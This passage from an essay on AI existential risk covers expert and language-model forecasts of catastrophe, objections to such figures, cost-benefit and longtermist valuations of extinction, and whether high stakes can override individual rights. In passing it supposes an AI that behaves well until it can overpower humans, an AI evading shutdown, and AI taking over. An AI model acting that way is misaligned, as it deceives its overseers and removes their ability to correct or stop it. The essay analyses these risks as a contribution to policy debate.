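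In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of experts answered a different question, about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's medians for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), published in September, gives the panel's overall medians.

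| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The bottom row is therefore the relevant one for anyone who already expects AI to surpass people soon. The outcome includes disasters far short of extinction but leaves out a loss of control in which few people die. Hubinger's figure is at least five times the panel's overall estimate for 2050, even though he was predicting something much worse within less than half the time. He may know things the panel doesn't, but a gap that large needs an explanation that outsiders can check.

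Forecasters can think an AI catastrophe is unlikely and still expect AI to do serious harm. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public.

### What it means when 241 language models agree

In November 2026 Kauk put the researchers' question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each available reasoning setting. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers had varied five times as much. At the default settings, 88% of answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

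The models may agree partly because they learned from much of the same text, which probably included the surveys. They mentioned polls, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Companies also train models in how to discuss sensitive subjects, which could push the answers closer together.

Agreement adds little when people, or models, share the same sources of error. If the errors of *n* forecasters are equally variable and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

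$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, which may well be too low for language models, 241 of them are worth about two.

The study is good evidence of what people will hear if they ask a chatbot about the risk. Kauk warns that the models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. He also found that the estimate for a typical model rose with price, from 7% at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. More capable models might assess the danger more accurately, or they might have absorbed more of what worried people have written, and the study can't show which explanation is right.

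A better test is how well models forecast on questions whose answers can be checked. In July 2026 one model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, and in September the institute began publishing the median forecasts of four leading models. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so agreement was weaker than in Kauk's study. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to events without precedent, and Alexander says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that researchers still need to learn how far it does.

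### Do the numbers rest on any evidence?

Critics say these figures are feelings expressed as statistics. In his November essay, Pinker ridiculed Alexander's estimates, which range from one in five to one in three, by pointing out that they make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison is telling because people bet money on the nomination and will find out who was right, whereas nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out. Pinker's interview with Michael Shermer, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026), discusses where such precise-sounding odds come from.

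Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. When the public hears "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, it assumes an expert has measured something. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, likewise objects that the figure has no data behind it and lends authority to a wild claim.

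Carlsmith answers that people who care about the future are betting on it whether or not they state the odds. A government that does nothing about AI is acting as if the risk were small or beyond its control. Pinker's own judgement that most doom scenarios are "preposterous" also implies a low probability, and it has no more of a track record than Hubinger's estimate.

This answer defends using probabilities but doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident that has never happened because they have tested the pumps and valves many times. Nobody has comparable data for Carlsmith's premises. Gold and Shendruk are therefore right that Hubinger's figure is not a measurement, and repeating it adds nothing to the reasons behind it. Those reasons, such as how models behave after reinforcement learning, can still be good evidence, but have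 to be judged directly.

Forecasts of smaller harms offer a partial check on estimates of catastrophe. Harford points out that people can observe losses of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and that these may be evidence about larger risks. A forecaster who expected many such losses and saw none would have a reason to lower their estimate of catastrophe too. The check would work less well for an AI that behaved well until it could overpower humans.

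### Do the warnings serve the industry?

Ball raises an objection more basic than the numbers, arguing that AI companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand. If the public accepts the myth, it will treat these men as the only people qualified to judge the danger. Others make the cruder charge that the warnings are advertising, a distraction from present harms, or a way to get rules that keep out smaller competitors.

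Alexander's evidence against the crude charge is strong. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, took part in a long recorded discussion of the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, so having money at stake doesn't reliably lead people to warn of the danger.

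None of this makes the warnings accurate. People who were already afraid of superintelligence had a special reason to join or found companies working on it, so worry is high inside those companies partly because of who went to work there. Academics who attend the same conferences and read the same papers aren't fully independent either. A company can also be sincere about the danger and still propose the remedy that suits it best. The fair response is to give little weight to the number of insiders who are afraid, and to examine closely any policy that would make their employers more powerful.

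Ball's point also applies to people who dismiss the danger. If AI companies have no special authority on whether humanity will survive, their reassurances shouldn't count for much. An outsider can then consider the arguments for each premise without first deciding which engineers to believe.

### Deciding when the estimates differ a hundredfold

Suppose a minister choosing a policy has only the two groups' figures, 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric average, the square root of the two figures' product, is about 1.5%. Both methods are respectable, but the first gives an answer more than six times as high as the second.

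It is more honest for the minister to ask how likely each group is to be right. If she gives the worried group only a 10% chance, her own estimate should be

$$0.1 \times 20\% + 0.9 \times 0.12\% \approx 2.1\%$$

This is about 17 times the sceptics' figure, even though she thinks they are probably right. To adopt their figure, she would have to be almost certain that the worried group was wrong, and the record of AI forecasts gives her little reason to be that certain.

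She may be able to judge a policy without settling on one estimate of the risk. For each policy, she can work out how high the risk would have to be to justify it, which also depends on [how much the survival of humanity is worth]. Requiring companies to report dangerous incidents might be worthwhile at a risk of 0.05%, so both groups should support it. A ten-year halt that delayed new medicines might need a risk of 5%, and whether to support it would then depend on which group she believed. A policy that needed a risk of 30% would be hard to justify on either group's estimate.

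A high probability of doom justifies a policy only if the policy would reduce it. A law that halved a 1% risk could be extremely valuable, while one that left a 20% risk unchanged would be useless. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may matter more than the overall probability when choosing a strategy. Harford makes a similar point with the example of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered that people might want that power in laptops and game consoles.

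The minister can also fund research that would bring the estimates closer together. Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare the arguments that guests on a popular technology podcast made about existential risk. The guests disagreed mainly about what would happen and what would cause it, and much less about values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Tests of whether operators can regain control of a misbehaving system would provide evidence about whether people could recover.

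Until there is such evidence, she could pass rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs, such as an AI system evading shutdown outside a test. Sceptics who think this will never happen would expect the rules to impose almost no burden, and the worried group would have restrictions ready before the next emergency.

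## How much the survival of humanity is worth

To judge a costly policy, the minister has to know how bad extinction would be as well as how likely it is. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of the world's people with one that kills everyone. If only the eight billion people alive now count, the second war is slightly worse, because it kills 80 million more. Parfit thought it was many times worse, because no one would be born afterward.

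The case for preventing extinction can rest only on what living people would lose, or it can also include everyone who might live later if humanity survives. Extinction would be terrible either way, but including future people could justify far greater sacrifices for a small reduction in the risk.

### Counting only people alive now

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and the low end of its range was about $7 million.

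Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates of the risks, they give the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They then list measures the US government could take, such as developing prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and funding AI safety research. They expect all of these together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans works out like this:

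1. The catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so cutting its probability by 0.1 points cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays at once and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

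The measures therefore pass the test, and they still pass if only Americans already alive count, since about 80% of the benefit goes to them. On assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement. If that reduction is worth $646 billion, the whole package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so the cautious version of the calculation leaves little room for error. The AI part is easier to defend because it is cheap. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

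But that money pays for research and policy work, and stopping AI development would cost far more. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a critic, McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now, because the benefits of AI are certain and there is no consensus that it poses such risks. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't require consensus, since it can weight a disaster by its probability, even if that is only 2%. But McGinnis is right that any benefits a regulation delays should count among its costs. Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't cover a ban, which would need its own.

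### Why governments can't simply count future people

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their calculation because including them "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming loss for those generations never to exist, even a minuscule cut in the risk of extinction is worth an extreme sacrifice now. A government that accepted this might pay scientists to stay away from any technology with the slightest danger. It might also build isolated colonies deep underground and train the residents to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and many kinds of medical care. Most citizens would withdraw their support, and Shulman and Thornley think there are clear moral objections to imposing the policy without it.

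They also argue that the extra sacrifice would achieve little, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test and later ones partly duplicate them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak destroys humanity's future. The total risk is 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the other as well removes only another quarter of a point. The government can still count citizens' concern for later generations among their preferences. If Americans were willing to pay $5 each a year for refuges that would help survivors rebuild, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

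The case from living people is stronger than this suggests if the danger from AI is several per cent. If a policy cut the chance of everyone dying by five percentage points, the benefit to Americans at $7 million per life would be about $115 trillion, more than three times their economy's annual output. Nobody could pay that, and the value of a statistical life isn't meant for risks so large, but people might well accept a heavy burden to remove them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that at a 1% risk, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to be safe. The model has no end date, but it discounts the future at 3% a year, so distant centuries hardly affect the estimate.

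The first case can justify a large burden, but only one that is worth it to the people who bear it, because they also get the safety.

### Astronomical value

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that anyone who wants as much well-being as possible should put safety far ahead of speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. That is a reason to hurry, but stars last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of all potential lives, whereas extinction would lose all of them. If the resources lasted a billion years, 1% of them would be ten million years' worth. Bostrom therefore concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay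 of over ten million years.

He accepted that this changes if only existing people matter. In that case extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each person, a loss he put in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. Existing people also have a reason to want new technology before they die of old age.

Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, turned the argument from future lives into a comparison of ways to spend money. Mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of it. Their most cautious estimate of the number of future people is 10¹⁴, which is ten billion per century for a million years. The average number of lives saved by the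 $1 billion is then

$$10^{14}\times 0.1\%\times 1\% = 10^{9}$$

or one per dollar. That is 4,000 times as many as the nets save. Their other estimates include some chance that people or conscious machines settle other planets, and they make the same calculation for asteroids and pandemics:

| Lives saved per $100 | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
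| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Mosquito nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the most cautious estimate, only AI spending saves more lives per dollar than the nets, and that result depends on two guesses. The first, that the risk is 0.1%, is hard to call alarmist, since the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's later exercise put it at 0.12% by 2100. The second, that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk, is much shakier, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports such figures. If the risk were 0.001% and the money removed only 0.001% of it, AI spending would save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than the nets, though they call that combination unreasonable.

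They were also writing when the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it, and they say this neglect is crucial to their argument. The hundredth billion dollars may not do a great deal of good, even if the next billion does. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise describe the standard case as being about a small set of risks and a small set of choices.

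### Whether creating happy lives adds value

All the large numbers in the table depend on the assumption that creating a happy life makes the world better, much as saving one does. Many people doubt this. A couple who decide not to have children haven't harmed the children they never had. According to "person-affecting" views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these views, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the 10¹⁴ people who would have been born later never exist, so their lives aren't counted in the loss.

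Ordinary opinion doesn't settle how much humanity's survival is worth. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, people tended to judge that creating happy people is good. In another, only 23% thought extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That figure rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today.

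Greaves and MacAskill concede that the value of preventing extinction may depend on this dispute, but point out that some AI catastrophes would leave a large population. A dictator could use AI police to crush every rebellion and then hand power to an AI that shared his ideology. People would be born with or without the dictatorship, so the issue would be how good their lives were. Someone with a very strict person-affecting view could still object that different people would be born under the dictatorship, so nobody would be worse off because of it. But by the same reasoning, wrecking the climate would harm nobody born centuries from now, which is very hard to believe. So even if creating happy people has no value, the second case still applies to a permanent dictatorship, though not to a painless extinction.

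It also fails if well-being counts for less merely because it comes later. At a discount of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 as much as a life today. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting, since a toothache a thousand years from now would hurt as much as one today.

### Thorstad's model

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) argues against holding both that the risk of extinction is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. It accepts that future happy lives count in full, but still finds that reducing the risk is not astronomically valuable.

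Suppose each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is

$$V = v(1-r)+v(1-r)^2+\dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If humanity were certain to survive this century, it would get v for this century plus V for the later ones. That sum is v/r. Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr, so the action is worth

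$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv$$

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on r, the risk per century. If r is 20%, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, but the future it protects is worth only five centuries on average, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If r is 1%, the same fractional cut adds only a tenth of a percentage point but protects an average of 100 centuries, so the gain is the same. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than one century.

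With ten billion lives per century and a 20% risk, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion for AI safety would still save the equivalent of 500,000 lives, or 0.05 per $100. This is twice as many as mosquito nets would save for the same money, though nowhere near 4,000 times as many. The model therefore removes the astronomical lead, but it doesn't follow that the money would be wasted. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth funding for the sake of living people alone.

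He also tries assumptions more favorable to his opponents. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value doesn't grow, but the risk is cut by a tenth in every future century, the cut is worth five-ninths as much as the present century. In each case, a higher risk makes the same fractional cut less valuable.

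### The time of perils

The best reply for his opponents is that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a dangerous period after they invent powerful technology, and that those that get through it become much safer. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a much lower level s for good. A safe future is worth v(1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

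$$fv\,[1-(1-r)^N]+fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-s)}{s}$$

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which can never exceed v. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, and it can be enormous. With r at 20% and f at a tenth, Thorstad gets these values, in present centuries:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
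| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period therefore has to be short and the later risk tiny. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

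He doubts the usual reasons for expecting humanity to be safe soon. Greater wisdom might help, but he finds little detail about how it would reduce the risk by the huge factor required. Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a few settlers on Mars would be unlikely to defeat an AI that had taken over the Earth. He sets aside the possibility most relevant here, that AI itself could end the danger by managing every other risk. A well-behaved superintelligence might do that, but a single authority powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe would be very hard to remove if it ruled badly.

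Even if the evidence for the time of perils is weak, the value may still be large. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table, with two dangerous centuries and a 0.01% risk afterwards, and otherwise accepts constant risk. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries, or 160 times its value if constant risk were certain. Even a 1-in-1,600 chance of the favourable case would double the value under constant risk. To keep the value small, Thorstad's supporters would have to be extremely confident that safety won't come, or deny that unlikely but enormous benefits should carry so much weight.

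### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Greaves and MacAskill consider a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always ranks such gambles above the safe option when the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

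The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that refusing every such gamble also has unwelcome consequences. Their argument starts with the thousand certain lives and offers a series of trades. Each trade makes the chance of success 1% smaller and the number of lives ten times as large, and most people would accept it. After about 2,750 trades, the chance is roughly one in a trillion. Anyone who prefers the original thousand lives to the final gamble must either refuse one of the trades or give up the rule that if B is better than A and C is better than B, C is better than A. Avoiding fanaticism completely would mean refusing some slight drop in probability, however large the prize became.

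Nobody has a fully satisfying answer to this problem, but it is smaller for AI policy than it first appears. A policy that cut a 5% risk to 4% would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing catastrophe. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's far more cautious estimate, spending $1 billion would cut the risk by one in 100,000. That is ten times the one-in-a-million risk of death from cycling 35 miles, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. An individual's effect is much smaller. On the same estimate, a $10,000 donation cuts the risk by one in ten billion. If AI were ten times as dangerous and the money still removed the same share of the risk, the cut would still be only one in a billion.

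A high risk of catastrophe also doesn't make a vast future more likely. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10¹⁸ future people could come entirely from a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system. Someone who distrusts tiny probabilities can reasonably ignore that chance and still take a 5% risk of everyone dying very seriously. The objection is therefore much stronger against the second case than against the first.

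### What each case could ask of people

If AI might well kill everyone within a few decades, the interests of living people are enough to support compulsory testing, inspections of data centres and public spending on safety research. They could even support a long and expensive pause, if it reduced the risk enough to be worth it to the people who bore the expense. The same is true of a limited loss of privacy, if the loss is counted as a harm.

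The harm of permanent disempowerment is harder to value, because Shulman and Thornley's method counts deaths, and a population that lost power but lived comfortably might suffer none. The first case would then depend on how much living people would give up to keep control for themselves and their children.

Any claim that living people should lose more than they can expect to gain depends on the second case. They might lose out in this way if governments closed hospitals to pay for underground refuges, held back medical technology for generations, or watched everyone indefinitely to remove a one-in-a-million risk. The claim that a donor should let identifiable children die of malaria for a minuscule cut in the risk of extinction also depends on the second case.

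The sacrifices could be far greater than that. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come and each counts as much as anyone living, cutting the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth more than the lives of everyone on Earth today. Greaves and MacAskill don't think this would justify atrocities. To justify them, the argument would need a further premise about when the value of an outcome overrides people's rights.

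## Whether very high stakes can override individual rights

Suppose a thief has copied the files of a dangerous AI system and gone into hiding. The police could lock up his sister, who had no part in the theft, for a year in the hope that he will return the files to free her. Officials correctly estimate that this would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million, which on average would save 8,000 of the people now alive.

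The sister's right to liberty is a side constraint, a moral limit on what anyone may do to a person even for a good end. Whether the government may lock her up depends on whether enough value can override that limit, and on whether a tiny chance of saving everyone counts as the right kind of value.

### Consequentialism, absolutism and thresholds

Consequentialists judge an act only by its results. They would lock her up unless another plan did more good, or the side effects, such as public fear of the police, were worse than losing 8,000 lives. Absolutists think some rights hold whatever the consequences, and they would leave her free if the liberty of innocent people is one of those rights. Threshold deontologists think rights bind until the harm of respecting them passes some high threshold. They might refuse to imprison her to save two people but agree to it to save everyone.

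| | Detention would certainly save 8,000 people | Detention would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million | Detention would prevent an otherwise certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Detain her | Detain her | Detain her |
| Threshold deontology | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold and on how expected deaths count | Detain her |
| Absolutism | Leave her free | Leave her free | Leave her free |

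The last column is very hard for absolutists, because sparing the sister a year in prison would mean that everyone dies, including her. The middle column is awkward for consequentialists, who treat it like the first even though the detention will almost certainly save nobody.

Threshold deontology avoids both extremes, but it has to put the threshold somewhere. If it were 5,000 deaths, the sister's right would protect her when 4,999 lives were at stake but not when 5,000 were. A vague threshold is less strange, since there is also no exact day on which a child becomes an adult. But a vague threshold is dangerous when officials already want to detain someone, because they can always decide that their case just meets it.

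### What the stakes-sensitivity principle allows

The principle that Greaves and MacAskill use to get from value to duty doesn't license locking up the sister. They hold that one ought to choose "a near-best option" when three conditions are all met:

- The "axiological stakes", meaning the differences in value between the options, are very high.
- There are "no serious side-constraints".
- The "personal prerogatives", meaning people's permissions to put their own interests first, are comparatively minor.

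Imprisoning an innocent person fails the second condition, so the principle doesn't apply. Greaves and MacAskill also leave room for absolute prohibitions, such as one on torture. They intend the principle for cases like a donor choosing between charities, a graduate choosing a career, or a society deciding how much to spend on the future.

To show that stakes matter at all, they cite Kant's notorious view that one shouldn't lie even to save a friend's life. They also point to wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. But a duty to make a sacrifice doesn't automatically give others permission to force it. A man who ought to give his savings to the war effort may still have a right that his neighbours don't take them.

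How much the principle permits depends on which violations count as "serious". Torture clearly does and a lie that saves a friend's life does not, but most of what a government might do about AI lies between the two, such as reading an engineer's messages or stopping a scientist from publishing. Someone who called all of these measures minor could use the principle to justify far more than Greaves and MacAskill intend.

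### The broader Stakes Principle

A much more permissive principle, which Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle, is easy to confuse with this one. He discusses it in *Staking Our Future*, a response to a 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's argument. The principle is that when the stakes are high, rights and prerogatives tend to be insignificant in comparison, so people ought simply to do whatever is best. That would justify imprisoning the sister. Mogensen thinks the principle is plausible at first sight, but false.

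His first counterexample comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. An accident has trapped Jones under equipment in a television station, where he is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left to play. Many people think the rescuers should free him no matter how many viewers this annoys.

Yet with enough viewers, leaving Jones there would produce the better outcome. Sparing a large crowd a slightly milder pain would be better than sparing Jones his. Sparing a much larger crowd a pain slightly milder than that would be better still, and so on until each person loses only an hour of football. If each outcome is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Mogensen accepts this conclusion about value but denies that the rescuers should act on it.

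The same series of steps doesn't prove that they should, because "may" and "ought" aren't transitive in the way "better than" is. A woman may break a lunch date to save a life at great risk to herself. She may also stay at home playing video games instead of taking that risk. But she may not break the lunch date to play video games.

Mogensen's main argument uses a different example, because extinction is very different from the missed football match in the Jones case. Hiroko has an infection that would cause a child conceived now to be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes for the example that blindness lowers a person's well-being, so waiting has the better outcome. But waiting doesn't benefit the blind child, who would never exist. Philosophers call this the Non-Identity Problem: when a choice determines who will exist, the worse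 option may be worse for nobody.

Most people think that Hiroko ought to wait. Mogensen challenges this view with two simpler choices. She could permissibly have a blind child if her only alternative were no child, and she could permissibly have no child if her only alternative were a sighted one. It is hard to explain, given this, why she may not have the blind child when a sighted one is also possible. And if she may make that choice once, she may make it any number of times, so the total loss of value could grow without limit. One outcome could therefore be better than another by any amount without anyone having a duty to bring it about.

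The same problem arises for the far future, because almost any large policy affects who will be born. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the Non-Identity argument would also free governments from most of their duty to act on climate change. Their reply is strong and makes it hard to believe that the argument removes every duty to improve the future.

Even if Mogensen is right, his argument protects the sister less than it might seem. He explains Hiroko's case by distinguishing a reason's justifying strength, which can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, from its requiring strength, which can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. He proposes that the happiness of a possible child has plenty of justifying strength but no requiring strength. This explains why a couple may, but need not, have a child who will burden their existing children. By the same reasoning, someone could say that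 trillions of happy future lives permit the government to imprison the sister without obliging it to. Mogensen's argument also leaves out the eight billion people already alive, for whom extinction would plainly be worse.

### Whether expected deaths count like certain ones

Suppose the threshold for locking up an innocent person for a year is preventing 1,000 deaths. If expected deaths count in full, the government may do it whenever that would cut the risk of extinction by one in eight million. If it also counts 10¹⁴ future people, a cut of one in 100 billion is enough. Nobody can measure effects that small, and almost any interference with anyone might have them. Threshold deontology would then forbid hardly anything that consequentialism recommends.

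But expected deaths must carry some moral weight. Mogensen dismisses the view that saving one known person always takes priority over reducing small risks to many. A health service that treated one dying patient instead of vaccinating the whole population, and so let millions die, would be making a terrible mistake.

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, explains how vaccination might differ from preventing a catastrophe. In her example, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research to protect a country of 100 million people. The country faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill everyone in it, and his donation would halve that risk. On average, the research would save 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment.

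Curran asks what Arthur should do if morality limits how far we can add up different people's claims. Some theories with this limit never add claims together, and others add only those strong enough to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. On her test, a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one if someone could permissibly refuse to suffer the smaller harm to save another person from the larger. In her example, Harry sees a child choking across a road, and there is a tiny chance that a car will appear and kill him if he crosses. He ought to cross. A claim to avoid a tiny risk of death is therefore not relevant to a claim to avoid almost certain death, and no number of these weaker claims can outweigh the stronger one.

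On these theories, Arthur has to pay for the treatment, because each patient has a claim to avoid near-certain death, while each of the 100 million people has a claim to avoid only a one-in-two-million risk.

The research would save 50 people only on average, because a catastrophe kills everyone or no one. If everyone ran a separate risk, about 50 more people would die without the research, and they would be real even if nobody knew their names. Here the risk is shared, so Arthur can't tell the patients that he let them die so that 50 others could live, only that there was a one-in-two-million chance that he would save the whole country.

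The sister's case has the same structure. Each of the eight billion people alive has a claim to avoid a one-in-a-million risk, about the same as the risk of a long bicycle ride. Someone who could spare a stranger a year in prison by taking that risk ought to take it. So on Curran's test, the eight billion claims don't add up against the sister's. She also has a stronger complaint than the patients, because the government would be harming her, whereas Arthur would only be failing to help them.

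Curran aims the argument at longtermism, but it also applies to people alive now, like the 100 million in her example. Future people's claims are weak because we can rarely do much to improve any one person's prospects thousands of years from now. If AI is as dangerous as Hubinger thinks, living people's claims could be much stronger. A policy that cut everyone's risk of death by five percentage points would give each person a nontrivial claim, and a person may well refuse a 1-in-20 chance of death to spare a stranger a year in prison. Billions of such claims could then be added together. But justifying harm to the stranger would take more than claims strong enough to compete with the stranger's own claim to help.

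#### Objections to limiting aggregation

The limit on adding claims also has problems. Greaves and MacAskill give the examples of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War and a citizen deciding whether to vote. Neither could do more than slightly improve any other person's prospects, but in at least some cases like these there is clearly a duty to act. They concede that none of their examples involves abandoning many identifiable people. Curran admits that her reasoning seems to rule out a good deal of ordinary work against natural disasters. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently protect people like Jones and also permit that work.

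Another problem is deciding what counts as one act. Suppose the government detains 50,000 innocent people, and each detention cuts the risk of extinction by a further one in a million. Each detention fails Curran's test by itself, but the whole programme cuts everyone's risk of death by five percentage points and might pass. Officials shouldn't be able to change the answer by describing their plan differently, but there is no generally accepted rule for preventing this.

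Marina Moreno takes a more radical position in *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2022). She follows the philosopher John Taurek, who imagined six people in need of a drug. One needs the whole supply to survive, while the other five need only a fifth of it each. Taurek argued that letting the five die would be worse for each of them, but nobody would suffer all five deaths. He concluded that the number of people who would die doesn't count.

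Moreno argues that this view favours work on the near and medium term, despite first appearing to favour work on the long-term future too, because the probability of making a difference to anyone in the long-term future is low. The medium term could include AI if the danger is only decades away. But few people will accept that numbers never matter. A lifeboat crew that can reach only one of two sinking ships surely has a reason to choose the one with a thousand passengers over the one with a single sailor.

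Curran's less extreme view gives threshold deontologists a plausible answer. On this view, expected deaths still count, but for less than certain deaths when the chance of saving anyone is minute. Nobody has established how large this discount should be. Any discount large enough to matter would make a one-in-a-million chance of benefit a poor reason to imprison people, but it would do much less to weaken the case for a policy that removed several percentage points of risk.

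### Is there a duty to make the future go best?

All this assumes that people have a strong duty to improve the future, which a right might then limit. Charlotte Unruh denies this in *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). In her view, the duty to help others is itself limited. People must help often enough, but they may choose whom to help and how, even when the best option would require little sacrifice. Giving to people in need today and saving resources for future generations would then be two acceptable ways of meeting the same duty.

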